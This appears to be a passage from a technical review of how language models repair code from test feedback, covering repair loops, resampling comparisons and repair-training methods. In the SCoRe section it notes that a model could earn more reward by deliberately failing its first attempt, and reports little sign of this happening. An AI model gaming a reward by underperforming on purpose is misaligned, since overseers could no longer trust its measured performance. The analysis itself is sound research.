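The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show that a large gain from the first repair can be misleading. Both used MBPP, and they differed mainly in when the model saw the tests. The first repair added 4.6% when the tests were in the first prompt, but multiplied the number of completed tasks almost tenfold when they appeared only in the feedback. MBPP descriptions often leave out the function's name, which appears only in the tests, so many first programs probably failed for that reason alone. In this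 case, the model used the feedback as a missing part of the task description, not as a diagnosis of a fault.

### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to turn the falling returns into a rule for when to stop repairing. They measure effectiveness at each attempt as the number of problems solved at that attempt divided by the number still unsolved before it. They then fit an exponential curve:

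E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

E₀ is the effectiveness of the first program, t is the number of repairs, and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness falls by θ percent after

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

repairs, rounded up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, λ is about 1.11. Half of the effectiveness is gone after 0.62 repairs, which rounds up to one, and 80% is gone after 1.44, which rounds up to two. The curve fitted 13 of the 18 models very well, although each fit used at most six points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, too few to fit a curve.

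Adnan and Kuhn describe the decline as a loss of debugging capability, with most models losing 60 to 80% within two or three attempts. But blind resampling can produce the same decline. On the three HumanEval problems in the first section, Codex's success rate fell from 36% on the first fresh attempt to 12% on the second, and the same arithmetic gives 8% for the third. By the index's measure, that is a 78% drop in effectiveness, even though the chance of solving each problem stayed the same. The rate falls because the easy problems are mostly solved on earlier attempts and aren't tried again.

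The *fresh start* experiment provides better evidence that repair itself becomes less effective with repeated attempts. At the point the formula gives, the system deletes the failed programs and feedback and starts again from the problem statement, keeping the total at six attempts. Restarting at the 50% point raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 72.6% to 82.3% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B's from 84.1% to 92.1%. Seven of the nine models improved, and the other two each solved one problem fewer. At the 80% point all nine improved, two of them by less than a percentage point. The difficulty of the remaining problems cannot explain these gains, because a restarted loop faces the same problems. Anchoring is a likelier cause, since a fresh start removes the failed program from the prompt.

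### What the curves leave out

All these curves compare another repair with stopping. A rise at the third repair shows that continuing solved more problems than stopping after the second, but a third fresh attempt might have solved as many or more. Kiecker and colleagues explicitly set this question aside and ask only how much each further repair adds to tools that already have a repair loop.

A flat curve is just as easy to misread, because the model may still be able to solve the problems left at the end of a repair loop. In the trace experiment by Adnan and Kuhn, fresh attempts solved half of the HumanEval tasks that the repair loop had failed to solve. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reran Reflexion and LDB on HumanEval and found that calling the model up to five times, with gradually increasing randomness, was about as accurate. The two debugging systems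 cost over 50% more than these repeated calls.

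## Does feedback beat simply trying again?

In the evidence so far, feedback does not beat trying again for small models with no special training in repair. Sampling new programs without feedback solves about as many tasks as giving the model real test feedback, and often more, apparently because a model that sees its failed program tends to repeat it. There is less evidence on larger models, but it is somewhat more favorable to feedback, especially when a better programmer explains the fault.

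To separate the value of feedback from the value of another attempt, researchers vary what the retry prompt contains. These are the main versions for the faulty `has_close` function:

| Retry | What follows the original task in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | Nothing |
| Failed program alone | The faulty function and a request for a new one |
| Placebo feedback | The faulty function and a message that fits any failure, such as "Your program is incorrect" |
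| Real feedback | The faulty function and "Input [1, 5, 1.2], 0.5: expected True, got False" |

If a model does better with real feedback than with a placebo, it is using the content of the message. Feedback still may not be worthwhile, because the message may only offset the harm of having the failed program in the prompt. Only a comparison with blind resampling shows whether feedback is a better use of the same attempts.

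### Repair trees

Olausson and colleagues compared repair with blind resampling for Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems. They used the same tests for feedback and scoring, so there were no hidden tests.

In their design, the model first writes several independent programs. If none passes, it gets each failed program back with its error message, explains the fault and writes a repair. It can do this several times for each program, so the attempts form a tree. With n initial programs and r repairs of each, the tree contains

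k = n + n × r

programs, and the fair comparison is with k fresh programs from the same model.

Whether repair beats fresh sampling depends on how the programs are split between initial attempts and repairs, as well as on their total number. On APPS, GPT-4 with 10 initial programs and one repair of each (20 in all) had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With 2 initial programs and 10 repairs of each (22 in all), the ratio was 0.97. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a varied set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

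With the most favourable tree shapes, repair beat blind resampling by a relative 8% for GPT-4 on APPS, and by 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. On APPS, GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with the largest number of initial programs. The overall pattern was the same when counting tokens instead of programs.

It was hard to predict when repairing a program would work better than starting over, because both succeed more often on easy problems.

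### Better explanations

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at explaining their own mistakes, so they had a stronger model write the explanations while the weaker one still wrote the programs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained faults for Code Llama, and GPT-4 did so for GPT-3.5. At every budget, each pair beat the weaker model alone, whether that model repaired its own programs or sampled new ones without feedback. However, the budget counted only programs, so it left out the stronger model's higher price.

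Sixteen human programmers then explained the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. Each program got two explanations from the programmers and two from GPT-4, which wrote 25 repairs from each explanation.

| Problems | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
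| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's explanations were plainly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers also suggested large changes to the code slightly more often, and sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Almost none of them wrote code for the model to copy. GPT-4 was evidently more reliable at using a good explanation than at producing one.

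### Contest problems

Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, compared up to three turns of feedback with three fresh attempts on the 165 test problems of CodeContests. In both cases, the system submitted one program, chosen by its results on the public tests, and hidden tests scored it. They also tried each method with extra prompts that ask the model to reason about the problem. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

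| Model | Three fresh attempts | Up to three turns | Fresh attempts with reasoning | Turns with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9 | 35.4 | 31.8 | 40.1 |

Feedback alone helped the two Llama models a little and hurt GPT-4o. The experiment used a low sampling temperature, which makes repeated attempts more alike and so makes retrying without feedback less effective. At a higher temperature, Llama 3.1 70B scored 24.1% with or without feedback, and the 8B models did slightly worse with it.

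With reasoning prompts, multi-turn feedback beat fresh attempts for all three models, by 8.3 points for the 405B model. For the Llama 3.1 models, the best multi-turn version asked for reasoning only after a program had failed. The two methods therefore used different prompts, so we can't attribute the lead to the test output alone.

More detailed feedback also made successive programs more alike. Zheng and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback: pass or fail only, the failed tests, all the test results, and values recorded while the program ran. Scores differed little, but most models did best with the simpler kinds. The researchers argue that small edits are enough to fix simple bugs, but hard problems often need a new approach.

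### Choosing which program to repair

A system can also combine feedback with fresh attempts. In *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024), Tang, Hu and colleagues treated each model call as a choice between refining the program that passes the most tests and refining one that has been refined less often. Their method, REx, also determines when to generate a new program from scratch.

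REx uses *Thompson sampling*, a standard way to divide attempts among options of unknown value. For each program, it draws a random number from a probability distribution and refines the program with the highest draw. *TGPR* (2025), a paper on training models to debug, uses a rule of the same kind. If h is the share of tests a program passes, N the number of failed attempts to refine it, and C a constant that sets how much h counts, the distribution is

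Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

With C = 20, a program that passes 8 of 10 tests has an average draw of 17/22, or 0.77, and one that passes 6 of 10 has an average of 13/22, or 0.59. The first program will usually have the higher draw. After ten failed refinements, its average falls to 17/32, or 0.53, and the second program becomes more likely to have the higher draw. The rule limits the harm from anchoring by moving on from a program that isn't improving.

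Tang and colleagues report that REx solved more problems with fewer model calls on contest programming, visual puzzles and loop invariants (conditions used to prove programs correct). Earlier systems mostly refined the best program or worked through every program in order. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) extends the idea with a learned ranking of proposed repairs, based on their content as well as test scores.

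### Verma's four retries

None of these experiments shows which part of the retry prompt helps or harms. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested the parts separately on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks with more tests than the original MBPP. It used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote one program per task and had up to eight retries if the program failed.

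The placebo was the failed program with a notice that it was wrong. Real feedback replaced the notice with the failing input, the expected value and the actual one. In a fourth condition, the model also had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting, much as in Reflexion. The table shows the share of tasks solved:

| Retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
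| Blind resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Real feedback | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Real feedback and diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

At 1.5B, blind resampling adds 18.3 points over no retries, while real feedback appears to add 12.2, so the feedback loop wasted some of its attempts. Showing the model its failed program with the placebo notice lowered the score by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B relative to blind resampling, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. At 7B, the methods scored nearly the same.

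The content of the feedback made no detectable difference. Real feedback and the placebo tied for the 1.5B model, and the leads of 2.6 and 0.8 points for the larger models could be due to chance. The same tests supplied the feedback and scored the programs, which should if anything have favoured real feedback.

Blind resampling also used the fewest output tokens. At 1.5B it used 63,000, compared with 129,000 for real feedback and 345,000 with a diagnosis. At 7B it used 49,000, slightly fewer than the 55,000 for plain feedback. These counts exclude prompts, which are shortest for blind resampling.

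### Anchoring

Verma's explanation is that the model anchors on the failed program. He compared the text of each program with the one before it. When the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14% under blind resampling. Asking the model for a diagnosis first cut the near-copies by about a third, and this condition did at least as well as the other two that showed the failed program.

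The 7B model anchored on its failed programs about as strongly as the smaller models did, but this hurt its performance less. Verma suggests this is because a better model's failed programs are closer to correct.

Two further runs ruled out weight compression and model family as explanations for the penalty. The main experiment used compressed weights, but with feedback the 1.5B model did just as badly at full precision. In another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, models scored lower with the placebo than with blind resampling, by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B.

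Across the six configurations, the penalty shrank as first-attempt success rose, with a correlation of 0.96. This is partly because a model that fails fewer first attempts has fewer tasks to retry, so any effect of the retry prompt changes its overall score less. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks retried gives 17% for DeepSeek 1.3B, 14 to 18% for Qwen 1.5B and 3B, 11% for DeepSeek 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. Per retried task, the penalty from anchoring seems to fall for the two strongest models, but it hardly differs among the rest, whose first-attempt success ranges from 20% to 60%.

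Verma also tested whether any extra code in the prompt would lower a small model's performance. Adding two solved examples from other tasks made no significant difference. The test measured only first attempts, and the added programs were correct, so it is only indirect evidence that the model's own failed program is the problem. The gains from fresh starts in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment also suggest this.

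### Tasks that eight samples had failed

One objection to Verma's result is that many of his tasks were easy enough for a second fresh attempt to solve. Feedback might matter more when fresh attempts keep failing. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested such cases with two Qwen2.5-Coder models and one DeepSeek-Coder model, ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. He collected 290 task-model pairs, covering 202 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in which none of eight earlier samples had passed the public tests.

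Each method then had four retries. Prompts that included code showed the program that had passed the most public tests so far. Real feedback listed up to six failed tests as facts about inputs and outputs. The placebo kept the same program and instructions but replaced the failed tests with an equal number of general bullet points about what a solution should do. A case counted as solved only if a single program passed both the public and hidden tests.

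| Retry | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 26 |
| Failed program and real facts | 26 |
| Blind resampling with an instruction to correct the failure | 23 |
| Real facts without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

Prompting with the failed program alone did much worse than blind resampling. The wording of the request probably isn't the cause, because adding the same instruction to the blind prompt lowered the total only from 26 to 23, which could be chance. The program also made the prompt much longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the code.

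The models solved 22 cases only with real facts and 7 only with the placebo, a net gain of 15 for real facts (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). They showed no sign of merely memorizing the answers in the prompt. With real facts, 26 of the 35 cases that passed the public tests also passed the hidden ones, compared with 26 of 42 for blind resampling.

But adding the facts only brought the loop back to solving as many cases as blind resampling. Each method solved 20 cases that the other didn't, so a system that used both would have solved more than either alone.

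The tie also depends on the number of retries. After two rounds, retrying with real facts had solved 17 cases and blind resampling had solved 8. Blind resampling caught up over the next two rounds, solving 7 and then 11 new cases after solving 4 in each of the first two. Independent attempts should not solve more new cases in later rounds, so the later gains were probably luck. A repeat of the experiment could easily favour either method.

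### Real feedback against a placebo

Verma and İşcan agree that seeing the failed program hurts small models' performance and that real feedback doesn't beat blind resampling overall. They disagree on whether the content of the feedback helps at all.

The choice of placebo doesn't explain this. Verma's placebo was a failed program with a short notice. The closest condition in İşcan's study was also a failed program with a similar notice, and his real facts beat it by 18 cases, a larger margin than over his own placebo.

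Three other differences could matter. İşcan's tasks were harder for the models, so retrying would solve fewer of them, with or without information. His prompts showed the best of at least eight programs, while Verma's started from a single first attempt, and a list of failed tests may be more useful beside a program that is partly right. İşcan also included up to six failed tests, while Verma describes only a failing input with its two values.

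Chance is at least as good an explanation. İşcan's lead of 15 cases is 5% of the cases he retried. Verma's 3B model solved about 10 more tasks with real feedback than with the placebo, or 6.5% of those it retried, which was too few to be statistically significant. Some of Verma's results could therefore include an undetected effect as large as İşcan's, although the compressed 1.5B model showed none.

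The lead that real facts had over the placebo in İşcan's study did not hold up in two smaller samples. In 60 other cases, the placebo did better, with three cases solved only with the placebo and one only with real facts. A later experiment used 69 cases in which the best program already passed at least a third of the public tests. Only one more case was solved with real facts than with the placebo, and a trace of the program's actual behaviour did no better.

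In those 69 near misses, however, real facts led to six more solved cases than blind resampling (p = 0.07), and the placebo led to five more. İşcan treats this as a null result, and the sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real. If it is real, it came mostly from seeing the program and hardly at all from the facts. That would fit Verma's account of anchoring, because staying close to a program helps when the program is nearly right.

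### Students and teachers

Small models may fail to use feedback because it is poor or because they can't act on it. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated these two causes by pairing a student, which writes the program, with a teacher, which explains what is wrong. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, each in both roles. One of their four benchmarks was 512 problems from the contest site Codeforces, with up to ten attempts per problem.

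The teacher saw the student's program and its test results, but not the correct solution. In the control condition, which Cupiał and colleagues call self-refinement, the student had no teacher and only a request to revise its program. These are the percentages of Codeforces problems solved within ten attempts:

| Student | Unguided retries | Its own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.8 | 1.6 | 21.3 |
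| Llama 8B | 14.5 | 12.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 71.9 | 81.4 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.2 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.5 | 82.4 | 86.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |

Average scores rose from the first attempt by 17.8 points with unguided retries, 23.8 with the student's own feedback and 35.1 with feedback from the best teacher. Unguided retries therefore produced about half the gain seen with the best teacher. Each condition had its own first attempts, and those in the unguided condition happened to score slightly higher. Comparing final scores instead of gains therefore reduces the advantage of the student's own feedback over unguided retries from 6 points to 4.2.

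That is close to the 5 points that a failing test added over a fixed notice in the comparison by Dai and colleagues. It is an average, though, and not every student improved. The students' own feedback lowered or did not change the scores of three Llama models (the two smallest and the 8B one), and it raised the scores of the other ten students. Some of those ten were also small, such as Qwen3.5 2B, which rose from 19.5% to 26.4%.

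The unguided retries kept the failed program in the prompt, so they show how the students did with that program but no feedback. If anchoring on the failed program held the students back, blind resampling, which leaves it out, would have done better than these retries. The experiment can't show whether any of the feedback would have beaten blind resampling.

The figure for the best teacher is also a little inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results, which favours lucky teachers. Averaged over all the teachers, the gain was 27.2 points. A strong teacher can also contribute its own knowledge of the problem. When Llama 1B goes from 1.6% to 21.3% with GPT-OSS 120B as its teacher, some of the improvement probably comes from hints about the algorithm that no test output contains.

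Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the student's ability to use feedback matters more than the choice of teacher. On Codeforces, the student accounted for 83% of the variation in gains and the teacher for about 10%. But those gains include the benefit of retrying. Gemma 4 31B gained far more than GPT-OSS 120B across all teachers, but the two models differed mainly in how much they gained from trying again. Unguided retries added 27.1 points for Gemma and 9.4 for GPT-OSS, and each model's own feedback added a further 5.3 and 4.7 points, respectively.

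### Larger models

Verma and İşcan tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, on short Python functions. Their results don't show how a model with better first attempts would perform, or how feedback works in a large software project, where a fresh attempt takes far more work than an edit.

Arimbur compared repair with blind resampling on HumanEval for four somewhat larger and newer models, with five attempts for each method:

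| Model | Repair | Blind resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout (17B active parameters) | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

The 8B model did better with fresh attempts, and the larger models did as well or better with repair. This fits the trend in Verma's results, but the leads were only four to six problems out of 164. The methods also differed in more than feedback, since the repair loop always chose the most probable token while the fresh attempts sampled randomly.

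Arimbur found that repair used 11 to 54% fewer tokens than blind resampling. Much of that saving may come from when each method stopped, because the repair loop ended as soon as a program passed, while blind resampling drew five programs for every problem. In Verma's experiment, both methods stopped at the first success, and blind resampling used fewer tokens.

Adnan and Kuhn's experiment also favours feedback, since execution traces beat fresh attempts on BigCodeBench with models of up to 72B parameters. The largest models in any of these comparisons with blind resampling are GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, and plain feedback helped one and hurt the other. Arimbur also measured repair with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but left them out of the resampling comparison because of the cost. It is therefore still unclear whether feedback beats a fresh attempt for the frontier models of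 2026.

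## How are models taught repair from examples?

Most of the models compared so far had no special training in repair. The simplest such training is supervised fine-tuning on triples of a failed program, the feedback on it and a corrected program. The main methods date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are outdated, but their control experiments still help to show whether this training teaches a model to use feedback.

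### A training example

In *LEDEX* (2024), Jiang, Li and colleagues trained three open models on examples like this one, shortened here:

| Part | Content | Does the model learn to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a function that adds up the elements of a tuple | No |
| Failed program | `return sum([nums])` | No |
| Feedback | `TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'tuple'` | No |
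| Explanation | The brackets put the tuple inside a list, so `sum` tries to add the whole tuple to a number | Yes |
| Corrected program | `return sum(nums)` | Yes |

The model reads all five parts, but the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, counts only the last two. If y is the text of the explanation and the corrected program, the loss is:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | task, failed program, feedback, earlier tokens of y)

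The sum leaves out the failed program because including it would train the model to write such programs. A second format leaves out the explanation, and the model has to produce only the fix.

The model can do well on this loss without using the feedback. If it can work out the corrected program from the task alone, it can ignore the error message. It can also copy from the failed program. Five of the six lines in the repaired `has_close` also appear in the failed version, so copying them gets most of the tokens right.

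### LEDEX: repairs that pass the tests

Jiang and colleagues started with about 12,000 problems from MBPP, APPS and CodeContests. They sampled 20 programs per problem from StarCoder and CodeLlama, ran them, and found 40,780 different programs that failed. They gave GPT-3.5 each failed program with its feedback, and it wrote explanations and fixes. The researchers kept only fixes that passed all the tests, which left 13,735 repairs, or about one for every three failed programs. They did not check the explanations separately, but counted each one as correct if the fix after it passed.

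After fine-tuning on these repairs and on correct first programs, StarCoder 15B fixed 16.3% of its failed programs in one attempt, up from 6.9%, averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both. CodeLlama 7B rose from 8.7% to 18.1%, and CodeLlama 13B from 11.6% to 19.0%. Asking for an explanation before the fix hardly changed these rates, though developers rated StarCoder's explanations 2.6 out of 5 after fine-tuning, up from 1.7.

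A control run with CodeLlama 7B shows that the repairs in the data made the difference. These are its scores on HumanEval:

| Fine-tuning data | First program | After one repair | Two fresh programs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 39.2% | 46% |
| Correct programs only | 40.1% | 42.9% | 51% |
| Correct programs and repairs | 37.0% | 52.7% | 48% |

The last column is a rough estimate of pass@2 from the published pass@1 and pass@10, assuming that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution. By this estimate, repair was clearly worse than a second blind attempt before training and slightly better afterwards. The same calculation for MBPP gives 44% for repair and 48% for two fresh programs before training, and 58% and 57% after it. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have stopped the failed program in the prompt from making the second attempt worse. Without a placebo condition,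 it is unclear whether the model also learned to use the content of the messages.

Some of the gain came from GPT-3.5's greater skill. On HumanEval and MBPP together, CodeLlama 7B's score after an explanation and a repair rose by 14.1 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the training repairs, 10.5 points when CodeLlama 34B wrote them, and 7.7 points when CodeLlama 7B wrote its own. CodeLlama 7B therefore achieved about half of the improvement without a stronger model.

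Jiang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning with PPO. The reward for a repaired program is:

R = 5 × (similarity + share of tests passed) − 5

Similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the program resembles known correct repairs. A program that passes half its tests and has a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 1.5, and one that passes them all with a similarity of 0.5 gets 2.5. The explanation gets a separate reward based on how closely it resembles explanations that came before correct repairs. This stage raised the repair rate by another 1 to 4 percentage points, much less than the fine-tuning had.

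### NExT: reasoning about traces

*NExT* trained PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, to reason in words about an execution trace before writing a fix. The trace appears as comments in the failed program, as in Adnan and Kuhn's format, but each comment lists only the variables that changed. The changes are numbered in order of execution, as in `# (1) left=1, right=5; (2) left=5, right=1.2`. The comments skip the middle iterations of long loops.

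The model learns from its own fixes, without a teacher model. The method starts from 10,047 failed programs that language models had written for MBPP problems, and uses only those that PaLM 2-L could fix at most 10% of the time. For each program, the model writes 32 fixes, each with its reasoning. The system keeps the fixes that pass the tests, along with their reasoning, and fine-tunes the original model on them. It repeats the process with the new model for ten rounds.

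The share of held-out programs that the model fixed in one attempt rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. Further runs took the traces away during training, testing or both:

| Model | Tested with traces | Tested without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2% | 19.0% |
| Trained with traces | 49.3% | 40.8% |
| Trained without traces | not tested | 44.1% |

Training without traces raised the score from 19.0% to 44.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on them. Including traces in both training and testing added about 5 points, close to the 4 points they added before any training. The model trained with traces did use them, since its score fell by 8.5 points when they were missing. Some of that effect may come from the program's return value, which is in the trace but apparently nowhere else in the prompt.

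The written reasoning mattered less than the traces when the model had only one attempt. On a separate set of faulty HumanEval programs, NExT raised the share fixed from 32.2% to 42.5%, while a version trained to write the fix directly reached 44.5%. But reasoning made repeated samples more varied, which raised pass@10 on the MBPP programs.

### OpenCodeInterpreter: multi-turn dialogues

Fine-tuning data can also contain whole conversations. For *OpenCodeInterpreter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled 68,000 of them. In about 51,000, GPT-3.5 writes a program, a computer runs it, and GPT-4 reads the output and replies, for up to three rounds. GPT-4 then plays a user who comments on the code. Another 16,600 join related questions and answers. In 500 more, GPT-4 writes faulty code on purpose and corrects it using the error message. The remaining 500 or so combine related LeetCode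 problems or different solutions to the same problem.

The team fine-tuned CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 models with up to 70 billion parameters on these dialogues and on twice as much single-turn data. Execution feedback raised the 6.7B DeepSeek-Coder version's average score across HumanEval and MBPP from 75.1% to 81.9%. But DeepSeek's own instruction-tuned model of the same size, which was not trained on these dialogues, gained almost as much, rising from 73.5% to 80.2%. The dialogues made more difference at 33B, where the model trained on them gained 4.2 points and DeepSeek's gained 2.0.

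It is also unclear which dialogues helped. A model trained without the LeetCode dialogues gained 3.9 points from feedback instead of 6.8. But those dialogues contain no failed programs or error messages, so they can hardly have taught the model to read feedback. The 500 deliberate corrections, which do contain errors, raised the score with feedback by less than a point. These differences are between single training runs and could be noise.

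### Dr. Boot: does the message add anything?

A direct test of the message comes from van der Vleuten (2023), in *Dr. Boot*, a master's thesis that used CodeT5, a model with only 770 million parameters. The method, called bootstrapping, builds a new training set in each of nine rounds:

1. The model writes a program for every training problem. Programs that pass the tests go into the training set.
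2. If a program fails, the model sees it again with feedback and tries to repair it. A successful repair goes into the training set, along with the failed program and the feedback.
3. If the repair also fails, the reference solution from the dataset takes its place as the target.
4. The original model is the starting point for fine-tuning on the new set, and the resulting model begins the next round.

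One group of models received only a notice that the code was wrong. Another received the Python error, or the value the program had returned and the test it had failed. A control group trained by bootstrapping without repairs. On the 500 test problems of MBPP, with an average over three training runs for each group, the results were:

| Training | First program | After one repair | Two fresh programs |
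|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 10.8% | 11.9% | 16.6% |
| Repairs with the notice | 13.5% | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Repairs with interpreter messages | 13.3% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

Training on repairs clearly helped the models, raising the gain from a repair attempt from 1 point to about 5. The interpreter messages did not add to this gain. When the models always chose their most probable token, those trained with the notice did slightly better than those trained with the messages, but the runs varied too much for the difference to be meaningful. In all three groups, writing two fresh programs worked better than writing one and repairing it.

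The two kinds of feedback were fairly similar. Every prompt already contained one test with its expected result, so the interpreter message added only the actual result or the error. If the program passed that test but failed a hidden one, the interpreter group also got only a fixed notice. The very small model in this comparison gained nothing from the extra information, but a larger model might have.

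Learning to repair also improved first attempts on MBPP, but it lowered the first-attempt score on the harder APPS problems from 0.28% to 0.19%. CodeT5 was built for prompts of up to 512 tokens, and most APPS problems are longer than that even before a failed program is added. Van der Vleuten suspects that the models often trained on repairs with the original task cut off.

### Why imitation can fail

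A model can learn to fix the errors in its fine-tuning data and still fail to fix errors in use. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to two problems they call distribution shift and behaviour collapse. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro for code. They asked the models to look for a possible mistake and rewrite the answer, but gave them no execution feedback.

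*Distribution shift* means that the errors in the training data are no longer the errors the model makes. The data contain mistakes from before training, but training changes the model's first answers and therefore its mistakes. To test this, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs of wrong and right answers to the same problem. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

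The code results show the same pattern. Fine-tuning on pairs raised the share of programs the model repaired from 47.3% to 59.8% on a fixed set of faulty MBPP programs. On HumanEval, where the model had to revise its own programs, its second attempt scored 3.0 points higher than its first before training, but 1.8 points lower after training. That difference is only about eight problems, so the mathematics experiment is stronger evidence.

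*Behaviour collapse* means that the model learns to leave its first answer almost unchanged. Before fine-tuning, the model's second attempt at mathematics problems changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 5.4% and 3.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. When the training data also included pairs of two correct answers, accuracy was 55.0% on both attempts, and no answer changed in either direction.

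Collapse may be milder in a loop with execution feedback, because the feedback shows that the program failed and that an unchanged copy will fail again. But it probably doesn't disappear, since in Verma's experiment, models without repair training often wrote near-copies of programs just marked wrong in the prompt.

### SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues designed a reinforcement learning method, SCoRe, to avoid both problems. The model being trained writes both attempts, so it is always trained on its current mistakes. This addresses distribution shift but not collapse. When they tried ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, the model again learned to keep its first answer, because leaving a good first answer unchanged can earn as much reward on the training problems as making a real correction.

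SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards a correct second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model, so the model can only gain by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer adds α to the reward, making a right answer wrong subtracts α, and leaving correctness unchanged adds nothing.

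Under this formula, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns a total reward of 1 + α, while two right attempts earn 2. When α is above 1, the model could therefore get more reward by failing the first attempt on purpose. The results show little sign of this. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% in mathematics and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on HumanEval, a difference of two problems.

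On HumanEval, SCoRe's second attempt reached 64.6%, a gain of 12.2 points over its first, compared with 3.0 points before training. In mathematics the gain was 4.4 points. It fell to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus, so both parts seem to matter. With a majority vote over 32 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy rose by 10.5 points when half of the answers were revisions and by 7.4 when all were independent.

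### Whose errors, and whose corrections?

The methods differ in how closely their training errors match the model's own:

| Method | Who wrote the failed attempts | Who wrote the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | Mostly GPT-3.5, some GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| LEDEX | StarCoder and CodeLlama before fine-tuning | GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 34B or the model itself |
| NExT | Language models, in a fixed set | The latest version of the model |
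| Dr. Boot | The latest version of the model | The latest version, or the reference solution |
| SCoRe | The model during training | The model during training |

Only Dr. Boot and SCoRe keep collecting new errors as the model changes. NExT updates the corrections in each round but keeps the same failed programs, so its high repair rate on a fixed set could overstate how well the model would repair its own mistakes.

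A reference solution used as the correction is written independently of the failed program and may use a completely different algorithm. In that case, the error message gives the model little help in predicting the correction, so the model learns mainly to write a good program regardless of the message. μCode, a method covered later, similarly relabels failed attempts with correct programs.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* trained Qwen2.5-Coder 3B to repair its own current failures, given their error messages, alongside GRPO. The target was a passing program from the same batch or, if none passed, the reference solution. The model repaired 4 of 34 failed programs before training and 3 of 36 after six rounds. These counts are too small to show that the training made repair worse, but they provide no evidence that training on current errors is enough.

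A model's own errors can also be the wrong ones to practise on. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model both to plant bugs and to fix them. The bugs became harder but less realistic, and the model got better at fixing artificial bugs but worse at fixing those in code written by people. Mixing in a small set of reference bugs, and rewarding planted bugs that resembled them, raised the average repair rate by 7 points over self-play without these changes.

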